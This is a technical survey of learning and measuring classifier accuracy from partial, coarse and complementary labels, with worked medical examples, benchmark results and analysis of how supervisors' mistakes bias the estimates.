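Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, prove that any γ below 1 is enough for learning, under certain assumptions. Every candidate set must contain the right answer, and each pair of a question and its set must be independent of the other pairs. The learner has a fixed collection of classifiers, one of which is always right, and picks one whose answers fall outside as few candidate sets as possible. The collection must have a finite Natarajan dimension, d, which measures how many different ways its classifiers can answer a batch of questions.

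When a classifier gives a wrong answer, the candidate set includes that answer with probability at most γ. The label exposes the error whenever the answer is outside the set, which happens with probability at least 1−γ. With four options and random rejections, the labels expose at least one error in three. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of questions will contradict about one label in 60, and its chance of getting through 300 labels without a contradiction is under 1%.

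This deals with one bad classifier, but a large collection contains many, and one of them might match every training candidate set by luck. To bound that chance, Liu and Dietterich imagine a second batch of questions as a test, pair each training question with a test question, and swap the members of each pair at random. If a classifier errs on exactly one question in a pair, the error is equally likely to land in either batch. No candidate set can reveal it in the test batch, and it goes undetected in the training batch with probability at most γ, so its overall chance of going undetected is at most (1+γ)/2. For a classifier with an error rate of at least ε to match every training candidate set, its errors must go undetected in about nε/2 pairs, where n is the number of training questions. The probability of this shrinks exponentially as n grows. Multiplying it by the number of different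 ways the collection can answer both batches gives a bound for all the classifiers together.

Solving for n, the learner's error rate will be below ε with probability at least 1−δ if

n > (4/θε) × [d × (ln 4d + 2 ln K + ln(1/θε)) + ln(1/δ) + 1], where θ = ln(2/(1+γ)).

The table gives the result for four options, d = 10, and ε and δ both 5%.

| Ambiguity degree | Smallest share of errors exposed | Labels sufficient |
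|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary labels) | 100% | 12,000 |
| 2/3 (random rejections) | 33% | 51,000 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 200,000 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.4 million |
| 1 | 0% | no finite number |

These figures would be a poor basis for a budget, because the theorem covers the worst case and its bound is useless for modern neural networks. Seo and Huh (2020), in *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning*, trained networks with about 100,000 parameters on roughly 10,000 examples. In theory, networks of that size could fit almost any set of labels without learning anything that applies to new examples, but the gap between their true error rate and the rate at which they contradicted the training labels shrank as the data grew. The useful part of the theorem is its condition that supervisors must have some chance of excluding each wrong answer.

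Yoshida and colleagues show that a low ambiguity degree guarantees an invertible matrix with two or three possible answers, but not with four. Suppose the only candidate sets are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, and each answer produces each of the two sets containing it half the time. The ambiguity degree is only 0.5, but the matrix is not invertible, because an even mix of 1s and 2s produces all four sets equally often, and so does an even mix of 3s and 4s. The learning theorem still applies here because it assumes that each question has one right answer. If a question receives both {1,3} and {1,4}, its answer must be 1.

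### Learning when the condition fails

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as another example from Yoshida and colleagues shows. There are two answers, and the only labels are {1} and {1,2}. Answer 1 could be heart disease, answer 2 anything else, and the supervisor a doctor who sometimes confirms heart disease and otherwise says she can't tell. When answer 2 is correct, the label always includes answer 1 too, so the ambiguity degree is 1. A classifier that diagnoses heart disease in everyone never contradicts a label.

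But suppose the hospital knows that the doctor confirms heart disease in half of the patients who have it. If she confirms it in 30% of all patients, then 60% have it. The hospital can repeat this calculation for any group of similar patients, and a large group with no confirmations contains almost no heart disease. The matrix is invertible, so the labels determine the right answer even though they never rule out heart disease for any individual patient.

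The learner that Liu and Dietterich study would miss this, because it checks only whether a classifier's answers fall inside the sets and ignores how often each set appears. They acknowledge that their condition is stronger than this kind of learner needs, and offer a weaker one. It uses a ratio for each imperfect classifier in the collection the learner chooses from: the share of questions on which the classifier contradicts a label, divided by the share on which it is wrong. Learning is possible if all these ratios exceed some fixed positive number. Under this condition, a wrong answer that always appears in the set is harmless if no classifier in the collection ever gives it. They also prove a converse, that if the collection includes a classifier that is sometimes wrong but never contradicts a label, this kind of learner cannot be sure of finding the right classifier.

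### Broad categories

A separate theory covers coarse labels and requires less knowledge of how often supervisors give each label. In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels*, Fotakis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023) represent each supervisor by a partition of all the answers into categories that don't overlap. In their example, a dog expert names the breed of every dog but labels every cat "cat", while a cat expert names the breed of every cat but labels every dog "dog". Each photograph goes to an expert chosen at random, who reports the category that contains the right answer.

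They require this process to be "information preserving". The process is α-information preserving if, for any two possible distributions of the correct answers, the distance between the resulting distributions of coarse labels is at least α times the distance between the original two. Both distances are total variation distances, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the condition holds only for α = 0, the labels do not identify the distribution of correct answers. The dog and cat experts, each labelling half the photographs, achieve α = ½.

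The protocol of Yin and colleagues also fits this model. A randomly chosen specialist confirms or rejects the option from her own field, so each specialist divides the options into her own and the rest. If her judgments are always correct, the definition gives α = 2/K, or ½ for four options and ⅛ for sixteen.

Fotakis and colleagues prove that any problem a statistical-query algorithm can learn efficiently from exact labels, it can also learn efficiently from information-preserving coarse labels. A statistical query asks for the average, over all questions, of some number that depends on the question and its correct answer. A classifier's error rate is one such average, and the gradients that training follows are others. The method estimates these averages without working out the answer to any individual question:

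1. It splits the average into one part for each possible answer, and handles the parts separately. The part for answer 1 covers the questions whose correct answer is 1.
2. To estimate that part, it keeps each question with a probability equal to the number the query would assign if answer 1 were correct. (This assumes numbers between 0 and 1, and negative ones need a small adjustment.) The coarse label plays no role in what it keeps.
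3. It finds the distribution of correct answers that best explains the coarse labels on the questions it kept.
4. It multiplies the share of answer 1 in that distribution by the average probability of keeping a question. If it keeps 40% of questions and answer 1 is correct for a quarter of those, this part of the average is 0.1.

To estimate an average to within τ, the method needs a number of labels proportional to k⁴/(τ³α²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the number of exact answers. Complexity theory counts this as efficient because it is polynomial, but the number can still be enormous. With α = 2/k for the specialists and τ = 0.1, and ignoring constants as well, the formula gives about a million labels for four options and about four billion for sixteen. These are upper limits, and real problems may need far fewer.

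The same paper contains a hardness result for numerical answers rather than a list of options. The task is to estimate the mean of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in many dimensions when supervisors report only a region containing each point. A reasonable number of samples is enough if every region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a single measurement, "between 37 and 39 degrees" is convex, but "below 35 or above 40" is not. If regions can be non-convex, even finding a mean that roughly reproduces the observed labels is NP-hard.

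*Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) settled two questions that this left open. It gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for convex regions, and it showed that convex regions fail to identify the mean exactly when practically every region extends without limit along the same direction. For example, if temperature and blood pressure are independent, a form that records only a patient's temperature range provides no information about average blood pressure, however many patients fill it in.

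### Wrong answers that nobody rules out

Now suppose some patients have an embolism too small for any test to show. The cardiologist and the gastroenterologist correctly rule out their own diseases. The lung specialist can't tell, and the psychiatrist never rules out panic disorder in someone so frightened and breathless. Every candidate set for these patients therefore contains both "embolism" and "panic disorder". A model that diagnoses panic disorder in all these patients is always wrong but never contradicts a label. Collecting more labels from the same specialists would not change this.

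The ambiguity degree is a maximum, so this one group of patients raises it to 1 for the whole scheme. Liu and Dietterich's guarantee then no longer applies, even though the labels may still separate heart disease from the other answers well. Wang and colleagues therefore also define separation for each pair of answers, so a developer can see which pairs the labels fail to separate.

False labels make matters worse. Wang and colleagues show that a learner can tolerate some candidate sets that leave out the right answer, as long as the right answer appears in the sets more often than any particular wrong one does. Suppose the lung specialist wrongly rules out an embolism in 3% of these patients. The correct diagnosis now contradicts 3% of the labels, and panic disorder still contradicts none. A learner that minimises contradictions will choose panic disorder, and more labels will only make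 it more certain to do so. (A blind spot that supervisors share also inflates estimates of a model's accuracy.)

This is a weakness in a method for overseeing AI. If every specialist finds a mistaken answer plausible, none of them will exclude it, and a model more capable than its supervisors may make more mistakes of this kind than obvious ones.

Some ties between answers can be found by inspecting the labels. *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models* (Katz-Samuels and Scott, 2018) covers the case where a developer knows which answers each set contains but not how often each answer is the correct one. If two answers appear in exactly the same sets, swapping their names throughout would leave the data unchanged. The developer can easily count how often each answer appears without the other, and a zero in a large dataset is a clear warning that the labels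 may not distinguish the two.

A high count does not prove there is no tie. Supervisors might often rule out panic disorder in patients with heart disease but never in patients with an embolism. The count would still be high, and detecting the difference would require knowing which patients had an embolism.

### What can break the tie

Knowing how supervisors behave can be enough if the tie holds in only one direction. Suppose the lung specialist rules out an embolism in 40% of patients who have panic disorder and in none who have an embolism. If he then rules it out in 40% of a large group of similar patients, that points to panic disorder, while 0% points to an embolism and 20% to an even mix. But if he never rules out an embolism in either group, and the other specialists also respond to both groups in the same way, the two rows of the matrix are identical, and even knowing the matrix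 perfectly would not help distinguish the two conditions.

The rates have to come from information other than the labels. In the earlier example of the doctor who confirmed heart disease in 30% of patients, suppose the hospital did not know how often she confirms a real case. The share of patients with heart disease could be 30%, if she confirms every real case, or 100%, if she confirms only 30% of them. The labels are also consistent with any share in between.

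Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, prove a similar result for merged image collections in which some photographs carry an exact label, such as "container ship", and others only a coarse one, such as "cargo ship". Some types, such as bulk carriers, never get an exact label. The labels put an upper limit on how often people label a container ship coarsely, but no lower limit. Even a developer who knows these rates can work out only the total probability of a category's unnamed types, because no label distinguishes them.

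To estimate the rates, Mohammad and Younis assume that all the classes in a category are equally common. They tested their method with this assumption on images of cars, birds and aircraft, with 90% of the labels coarse. It assigned 76% to 85% of the images from unnamed classes to the correct category without mistaking them for a named class. A hospital could estimate its specialists' rates from patients whose diagnosis later became clear but, as with gold questions, the specialists may behave differently on cases that stay unclear.

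Rough knowledge of annotators' error rates is sometimes enough to determine the right answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two annotators answer the same yes/no questions, and the developer knows only that the first is more accurate by some margin. Suppose that for one type of question the first annotator says yes 70% of the time and the second 60%. If the right answer is yes, their error rates are 30% and 40%. If it is no, their error rates are 70% and 60%, which contradicts what the developer knows, so the answer must be yes. This assumes that each annotator is equally likely to err whichever answer is right. The method would suit a hospital that trusts its specialists more than its trainees but can't say how accurate either group is.

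The most dependable remedy is to ask a different question. Yoshida and colleagues describe one annotator who can only separate class 1 from the rest and another who can only separate class 2 from the rest. Neither can identify all three classes alone, but together they can, even if each image goes to only one of them. But the new question must help separate the answers that the existing labels leave tied. Wang and colleagues prove that, without outside knowledge of how two sources are related, combining them separates a pair of answers only if at least one source already separates them alone. Adding more cardiologists would therefore not help with the patients who have small embolisms, but adding a test that sometimes rules out panic disorder would.

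The hospital must also record who gave each label. Suppose one annotator is right on 80% of yes/no questions and another on 20%. Each annotator's labels are useful alone, since the hospital can reverse the second one's answers. But if it mixes their labels in equal numbers without recording who gave them, "yes" and "no" each come up half the time whatever the truth is, so the labels no longer help identify the right answer.

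When the labels leave several classifiers equally good and nothing else breaks the tie, training still produces one of them, and which one depends on the model's design and what it has learned before. Seo and Huh suggest that this often works out well because training favours simple functions, and a network that fits inconsistent labels has to memorise them one by one, which requires a complicated function. Their simple method had the best average rank among twelve methods on four real datasets. The explanation is plausible, but those results don't show that simplicity can settle a true tie, because most wrong answers in these datasets are probably missing from the candidate sets some of the time.

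Under standard training with coarse labels, if a photograph of a bulk carrier is labeled "cargo ship", any type of cargo ship the model picks fits the label equally well. Only the named types, such as container ships, ever receive exact labels, so the model tends to call the bulk carrier a container ship. In Mohammad and Younis's experiments on cars, birds and aircraft, seven existing classifiers put at most 17% of images from unnamed classes in the right category without assigning them to the wrong type.

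A large language model starts with far more knowledge than these image classifiers, and it might correctly favour an embolism in patients for whom the specialists' labels allow both diagnoses. But the supervisors would be assuming this without having checked it, since their labels would be the same if the model favoured panic disorder. The hospital would learn more from following up a few dozen of these patients until their diagnoses became clear than from collecting thousands more rejections.

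## Measuring a model's accuracy from partial labels

If a hospital chooses at random what to ask its specialists, it can estimate how often a model's diagnoses are right without finding out which ones are. Because the choice is random, the hospital knows what share of the model's errors the specialists' answers should reveal.

### One random question per case

The protocol of Yin and colleagues assumes K options and K specialists, each responsible for one option. For each case, the hospital takes four steps:

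1. It draws one of the K options at random, giving each the same chance.
2. It asks the specialist responsible for that option, "Is it this one?"
3. It files a "yes" as an ordinary label.
4. It files a "no" as a complementary label.

Suppose the right answer is an embolism and the specialists make no mistakes. Each of the four options comes up a quarter of the time. The lung specialist says yes and the other three say no, so myocarditis, spasm and panic disorder each account for a third of the rejections. This satisfies the uniform assumption, which is that each wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out. The assumption holds for each case separately, so it holds even if some diseases are much more common than others.

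The random draw also decides which cases get an ordinary label. If specialists could choose which cases to label in full, they would probably pick easy ones, and the model would look more accurate than it is. Under the protocol, every case has the same 1/K chance of a yes, so the cases with a yes and the cases with a no are each a random sample of all the cases.

The draw must not depend on the model's answer, and the developer must not have trained the model on these labels. Yin and colleagues also warn against asking people for the most plausible wrong option, since the rejections would then no longer be uniform. (Mistakes by the specialists break the assumption too, and can push the estimate up or down.)

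### From rejections to accuracy

A hit occurs when the model's answer is the option that the specialist rejected. Only wrong answers can be hits. Each wrong answer is one of K−1 wrong options, so the specialist rejects it with probability 1/(K−1). With four options, a third of the model's errors are hits, so the hospital can multiply the hit rate by three to get the error rate.

Yin and colleagues write this in terms of q, the share of complementary labels that the model's answer avoids. If A is the model's accuracy, then

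q = A + (1−A) × (K−2)/(K−1) = (A+K−2)/(K−1).

The first term covers the right answers, which always avoid the rejected option, and the second covers the wrong answers that escape. Solving for A gives

A = (K−1)q − (K−2).

If the model picks the rejected option in 40 of 300 cases, q is 260/300, or 0.867, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.867 − 2, or 60%, which is much lower than q. Blind guessing among four options avoids the rejected one 75% of the time, and for that value of q the formula gives 25%, the correct accuracy for guessing.

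The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the procedure is the true accuracy. A single estimate can be far from the true value, or even negative. With 16 options and 465 rejections, each hit lowers the estimate by 3.2 points, so a model with 32 hits has an estimated accuracy of −3%.

A hospital with few psychiatrists may not want to draw all the options equally often. It can use unequal chances if it records them. If it asks a psychiatrist about panic disorder in 10% of cases, she will expose about 10% of the model's false diagnoses of panic disorder, so each of her hits counts as ten errors. The hospital can then estimate the error rate by adding up the weighted hits and dividing by the total number of cases. This estimate is noisier, because a few heavily weighted hits can change it a lot.

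### How many rejections replace one ordinary label

The number of hits varies by chance as the number of heads does in a series of coin tosses, so q has variance q(1−q)/n for n complementary labels. The formula multiplies q by K−1, which multiplies the variance by (K−1)². After substituting for q, the variance of the accuracy estimate is

(A+K−2)(1−A)/n.

With n ordinary labels, the variance would be A(1−A)/n. Dividing the variance for n complementary labels by this gives 1 + (K−2)/A, the number of complementary labels needed to measure accuracy as precisely as one ordinary label does.

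| True accuracy | 4 options | 10 options | 16 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 41 | 71 | 491 |
| 60% | 4.3 | 14 | 24 | 164 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 9.9 | 17 | 110 |

Complementary labels compare best with ordinary labels when the model is accurate. If the model is nearly always right, the uncertainty in the estimate comes from how many of its rare errors the labels happen to catch. Rejections catch on average one error in K−1, so the hospital needs about K−1 of them to replace each ordinary label. If the model is nearly always wrong, ordinary labels give almost the same result every time, so a few are enough. Rejections still miss most of the errors at random, so the number needed to replace each ordinary label grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches zero.

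This is convenient for overseeing strong models with short lists of options, but a disadvantage for weak models with long lists. A developer can't know the rate in advance because it depends on the accuracy being measured, but a small batch of ordinary labels gives a good enough first estimate.

### Combining the yeses and the noes

The protocol produces both kinds of label, and discarding either would waste information. On 400 questions with four options each, the specialists will give about 100 yeses and 300 noes. If the model is right 60% of the time, the yeses alone measure its accuracy with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and the noes alone with a standard error of 5.9 points.

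The best weighted average gives each estimate a weight proportional to one over its variance, here 59% for the yeses and 41% for the noes. Its standard error is 3.8 points, so the true accuracy will usually lie within about 7 points of it. About 170 ordinary labels would do as well. (The 300 noes are worth 300/4.33, or 69, ordinary labels, on top of the 100 that the hospital already has.)

Yin and colleagues also give a maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the accuracy that makes the observed counts most probable. Finding it requires solving a quadratic equation. Suppose the model agrees with 65 of the 100 yeses and picks the rejected option in 45 of the 300 noes. The estimated accuracy is 65% from the yeses and 55% from the noes. The weighted average is 61.3%, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is 60.9%. The two methods give similar results in large samples, and Yin and colleagues recommend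 the weighted average because it is more robust in practice.

That recommendation looks doubtful when there are few yeses. The weights depend on variances estimated from the same data, and the estimated variance for the yeses is zero if the model matches all of them. For example, 400 questions with 16 options each will produce about 25 yeses, and a model with 95% accuracy will match all of them 28% of the time. The weighted average then ignores the 375 noes and gives an accuracy of 100% with no uncertainty. Maximum likelihood still uses the noes, and gives about 98% if the model chose the ruled-out option on one of them. The weighted average also works if the hospital takes its weights from a separate pilot sample, and the estimate then stays exactly unbiased.

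Standard errors rely on an approximation that works well with hundreds of labels. Yin and colleagues prove bounds that are guaranteed to hold for any sample size, but these are wide. With 300 noes and four options, the bound puts the estimate within 23.5 points of the truth at 95% confidence, compared with about 11.5 under the usual approximation. Guaranteeing an estimate within 5 points of the truth at the same confidence takes about 6,600 noes.

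Differences between models are harder to detect than these figures may suggest. Over 300 noes, a model with 60% accuracy should have 40 hits and one with 65% accuracy should have 35, a difference of only five.

### Other ways to spend the same answers

A hospital that wants to measure a single model and already has the model's answers can get a more precise estimate by dropping the random draw. If the model says "embolism", the hospital asks the lung specialist whether it is an embolism. The specialist's reply shows whether the model is right, so it is as good as an ordinary label for this purpose, and no formula is needed. With 400 replies, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points instead of 3.8. The specialists need the same competence as in the random protocol.

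Labels from random questions don't depend on any model, so the hospital can collect them once and use them to score any number of models, including models that don't exist yet or the many candidates in an automated search. In the example with four options, 400 random answers are worth about 170 direct ones, so random questions need fewer answers in total once there are three models to score. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, the 400 are worth only about 30 direct ones, and random questions need fewer answers only from about 14 models on. Both comparisons slightly favour random questions, because models that give the same answer can share a direct question. Random questions also hide the model's answer from the specialists, who might be swayed by it.

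The hospital could also carry on after a no, asking one specialist after another until it knows the right answer. With four options this takes 2.25 answers per case on average, so 400 answers fully label 178 cases. That is slightly better than the 170 from the one-question protocol, and the result is a set of plain ordinary labels that anyone can use for anything. With 16 options, 400 answers fully label 47 cases, against the equivalent of 30. Asking once per case comes out ahead only for models that are right more than about 70% of the time with four options, or 89% with 16. (This counts only the specialists' answers as a cost. It also assumes that when all but one of the options are out, the last must be right.)

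A more general form of the yes/no question is whether the right answer is in a random group of options. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) studies how to train classifiers on the yes and no answers together, treating both as generated by the same process.

The same question can measure accuracy. If the group is a random half of 16 options, the answer exposes a wrong diagnosis whenever the model's choice and the right answer fall in different halves, which happens 8 times in 15. A question about a single option exposes a wrong diagnosis 2 times in 16. At 20% accuracy, 496 questions about random halves would give a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 6.5 for questions about single options. But few specialists could answer questions about random halves, because a random group of options doesn't match anyone's field.

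### Results on benchmarks

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, a program rather than a specialist generated every complementary label from a known answer, so the uniform assumption held by design.

Four of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Yin and colleagues used the 9,795 ten-option questions in MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. MedQA has four-option questions from United States medical licensing exams, and GPQA has four-option graduate-level science questions. From MATH, a collection of competition problems, they used 11,751 questions in a five-option format. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on the first three benchmarks. On MATH they tested the older GPT-4.1-nano, partly because GPT-5-nano scored too close to 100% for the estimators to differ visibly. They ran it both with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

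Each run used 300 ordinary labels, or 120 for GPQA, a small dataset. The complementary column uses the same number of complementary labels. The combined column adds K−1 times as many complementary labels to the ordinary ones (e.g. 2,700 for MMLU-Pro). All figures are percentages averaged over three runs, with the average standard error of a single run after the ± sign.

| Benchmark | Full answer key | Ordinary only | Complementary only | Combined |
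|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 44.2 | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH, step by step | 83.9 | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

The standard errors match the formulas. For example, the variance formula gives 8.0 points for 300 complementary labels on MMLU-Pro. Yin and colleagues point out that the close match between the complementary estimate and the full key on MedQA and GPQA is mostly luck, because single runs vary so much.

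The combined estimate for GPQA is 5.6 points too high, about three times the standard error of roughly 1.9 points expected for an average of three independent runs. Yin and colleagues caution that the full-key figure is also uncertain because the dataset is so small, but this explains only part of the error because the labels came from the same questions.

They also tried using enough complementary labels to match the precision of the ordinary ones, about 950 for MedQA and 3,400 for MMLU-Pro. On the five tests, the averages missed the full-key accuracy by 2 to 4 points, compared with the typical misses of 1 to 2.5 points expected from the formula. Three runs per test are too few to conclude much from this difference or to show that the estimator is unbiased, so the case for that rests on the algebra.

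The other two datasets are closer to the intended use, because each option corresponds to a field of expertise. EDINET-Bench contains 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, and Yin and colleagues extended it to 3,269. Medical Abstracts asks for the disease category of a research abstract. The label counts below were calculated from the reported standard errors, and the last two rows are approximate.

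| Dataset | Ordinary + complementary labels | Ordinary only | Complementary only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDINET-Bench | 31 + 465 | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| EDINET-Bench, extended | 204 + 3,065 | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Medical Abstracts | 2,300 + 9,000 | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

On the original EDINET-Bench, adding 465 rejections to 31 ordinary labels barely improves the accuracy estimate. When the model is 20% accurate, 71 rejections are worth one ordinary label, so all 465 are worth between six and seven. That is little benefit for someone paying sector analysts to give 465 answers. On Medical Abstracts, where there are fewer categories and the model is more accurate, the rejections cut the standard error by about a quarter.

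The way Yin and colleagues sampled the complementary labels in these tests is worth checking, because they describe a condition that converts each question into all K−1 of its possible "no" labels. Taken literally, this would reveal the answer, since 15 rejections for one report identify its industry. A wrong answer would match exactly one of the 15 rejected industries and a right answer would match none, so the formula would return the model's exact accuracy on those reports, just as ordinary labels would.

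The EDINET-Bench figures suggest that Yin and colleagues did something more sensible. The standard errors fit 31 ordinary and 465 complementary labels, which add up to the 496 reports, so each report probably got one label, as in the protocol. The counts alone don't prove this, since 15 rejections for each of 31 reports would also make 465. But if those were the same 31 reports that had the ordinary labels, the two estimates would be identical, instead of 19.4% and 10.8%. Anyone planning to rely on these results should check this point in the published code.

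### Candidate sets and the covering rate

If supervisors tick several possible answers instead of rejecting one, the natural score for a model is how often its answer is among those they ticked. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this the covering rate. It equals q when each set leaves out a single answer, equals the accuracy when each set contains one answer, and is 100% for any model when each set lists every option.

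If every set contains the right answer, the covering rate is at least as high as the accuracy, because it counts all the model's right answers plus any wrong answers that are in the set. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two is at most (1−A)γ, where A is the accuracy and γ is the ambiguity degree. If each question has four options, the labeler rejects one wrong option at random, and the model is 60% accurate, then γ is 2/3. The difference is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 27 points, so the covering rate is about 87%.

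If every wrong answer has the same probability c of being in the set, the excess is exactly (1−A)c, and the accuracy follows from the covering rate, CR:

A = (CR − c)/(1 − c).

If each question has one random rejection, c is (K−2)/(K−1) and the formula becomes the estimator of Yin and colleagues. For other sets, the hospital can work out c from their average size, which should be 1 + (K−1)c. If a general physician ticks three diagnoses out of ten on average, c is 2/9. A model with a covering rate of 90% then has an accuracy of 87%.

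A developer who only wants to choose the best of several models doesn't need to know c, as long as it is the same for all wrong answers. A higher expected covering rate then always means higher accuracy. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove this for the two standard ways of generating artificial candidate sets. In one, every set that contains the right answer, except the full list, is equally likely. In the other, each wrong answer is added to the set independently with the same probability.

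People include some wrong classes in their sets much more often than others. In the CIFAR-10 labels that Wang, Wu and colleagues collected on Mechanical Turk, which wrong classes were likely to appear depended on the true class. Under those conditions, the covering rate can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose doctors leave panic disorder in the set 95% of the time when it is wrong, but leave a spasm in only 20% of the time. A model with 70% accuracy whose errors are all spasms has a covering rate of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76%. A model with 60% accuracy whose errors are all panic disorder has a much higher covering rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 98%.

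A developer who knows γ can at least check whether such a reversal is possible, because the bound implies that accuracy lies between (CR−γ)/(1−γ) and CR. If γ is 95%, a model with a covering rate of 98% could have any accuracy from 60% to 98%, and a model with a covering rate of 76% could have any accuracy from 0 to 76%. These ranges overlap, so the developer can't tell from these labels which model is better.

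The covering rate worked quite well for choosing between versions of a classifier. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained an image network on the Mechanical Turk labels with each of 26 algorithms, under various settings. For each algorithm they kept the version with the highest covering rate on held-out candidate sets, then measured its accuracy with ordinary labels. When they pooled all ten workers' sets for each image, the versions they kept were at most 2.6 points less accurate than those chosen using ordinary labels. When they used only the largest single set per image, which left out the true class 17.6% of the time, the gap was at most 5.1 points.

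They also tried a score that uses the model's own probabilities. If the model's answer is in the candidate set, its credit is the answer's probability divided by the total probability the model assigns to the set. A model that gives 60% to its answer and 30% to the other candidates gets 60/90, or 0.67. The average credit equals the accuracy if the model's probabilities are correct and the chance of each set is the same whichever of its members is the right answer. But a model can raise this score just by becoming more confident. With one algorithm, choosing a classifier by this score gave 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while choosing by the covering rate gave 61%. The score would be risky for overseeing a model whose confidence nobody can check.

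The good results for the covering rate come from comparing versions of the same classifier, trained by the same algorithm on the same images. These versions probably make similar kinds of error, so uneven candidate sets inflate their scores by similar amounts. Two language models from different developers may well make different kinds of error, so a reversal like the one between spasms and panic disorder is a more serious risk for them.

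## What supervisors' mistakes do to the measurement

The accuracy formula assumes that specialists never reject a right answer. If they sometimes do, a good model can look much worse than it is. If they accept some of the model's wrong answers, it will look better than it is, and the labels may show no sign of the error. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may give biased or uncertain answers but don't work out the effect on the estimate. Except where a source is named, the formulas and worked figures below are new calculations based on their estimator, not published results.

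### Rejecting the right answer

Suppose a model with 80% accuracy answers 1,000 ten-option questions, each with a complementary label that rejects one option as wrong. If every label is true, the model picks the rejected option in about one in nine of its 200 errors, or 22 times. Each of these picks lowers the accuracy estimate by 0.9 points from 100%, so the estimate is about 80%, which is correct.

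Now suppose 4% of the labels name the correct answer, about the rate among the Mechanical Turk workers who rejected image classes, and the rest are still uniform over the wrong answers. The model answers 32 of the 40 falsely labeled questions correctly, and each of those answers counts as a hit. The 960 true labels add another 21 hits, so the total is 53 instead of 22, which lowers the estimated accuracy to 52%.

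In general, let e be the share of complementary labels that name the correct answer, and assume that these false labels are equally common whether the model is right or wrong. The hit rate is then Ae + (1−A)(1−e)/(K−1), and the expected estimate is

A + e(1 − KA).

The same expression equals 1/K + (1 − Ke)(A − 1/K), so false labels pull every model's estimate towards 1/K, the accuracy of blind guessing. In the example, the model's lead over guessing shrinks from 70 points to 42. The effect grows with the number of options. With the same 4% of false labels, the estimate would be 71% for four options and 33% for sixteen. Every model's lead shrinks by the same factor, so better models still have higher expected estimates, but the differences between them become harder to detect.

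A hospital that knows e can reverse the effect:

A = (estimate − e)/(1 − Ke).

Here that gives (0.52 − 0.04)/0.6, or 80%. But dividing by 0.6 magnifies chance variation, and the false hits add more, so the hospital needs about 6.5 times as many labels to reach the precision it would have had without the mistakes.

The correction also requires a very accurate estimate of e. Assuming e is 3% gives a corrected accuracy of 70%, while assuming 5% gives 94%. Measuring e with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 380 labels on questions with known answers. According to Mai and colleagues, researchers who estimate transition matrices commonly use only two to five examples per class with known labels. Fifty examples would give a standard error of 2.8 points for e, which is far too imprecise.

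The correction fails completely when e reaches 1/K. With ten options and 10% false labels, a label is as likely to name the right answer as any particular wrong one, as if the supervisor had chosen at random. The expected estimate is then 10% for every model, and the correction divides zero by zero.

### Mistakes in yes/no answers

In the yes/no protocol, a specialist can mistakenly say no to a case that is hers or yes to one that isn't. These two mistakes have quite different effects because the hospital asks most of its questions about wrong options.

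Of 1,000 questions with ten options, specialists are asked about the correct answer in about 100 and a wrong one in about 900. If they wrongly reject 10% of the correct answers, 10 of their 910 noes are false, so e is about 1.1% and the estimate for the model with 80% accuracy falls by nearly 8 points. They would have to reject more than a third of the correct answers for e to reach 4%. The same rate of mistakes therefore distorts the estimate much less under this protocol than when people are asked to name any wrong answer.

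Wrong yeses do more damage, and they affect the ordinary labels. If specialists say yes to 5% of other specialists' cases, they add 45 false yeses to the 100 true ones, so about 31% of the ordinary labels are false. The model will seldom match the false labels, so its accuracy measured on the yeses drops to 56%. The noes are still true and still give an accuracy of 80%. A hospital that combined the two estimates in the usual weighted average would get about 67%.

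The table shows the expected results for ten options and a model with 80% accuracy, with mistakes that are unrelated to the model's.

| Specialists' mistakes | Share of yeses | Accuracy from yeses | Accuracy from noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| No to 10% of their own cases | 9% | 80% | 72% |
| Yes to 5% of others' cases | 14.5% | 56% | 80% |
| Both of the above | 13.5% | 54% | 72% |
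| No to 18% of their own, yes to 2% of others' | 10% | 66% | 66% |

### Checks that need no answer key

The table suggests two checks for mistakes. If specialists make no mistakes, they say yes to 1/K of the questions, and the yeses and noes give the same accuracy estimate, apart from chance. The last row would pass both checks even though its estimates are 14 points too low, because its 18 false yeses offset its 18 missing ones.

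It is no coincidence that both checks fail together. Because the hospital draws the options at random, it asks about the model's own answer in 1/K of the questions, whatever the specialists reply. Each of these questions ends in either a yes that matches the model or a no that counts as a hit. If y is the share of yeses, the two expected estimates must therefore satisfy

y × (accuracy from yeses) + (1−y) × (1 − accuracy from noes)/(K−1) = 1/K.

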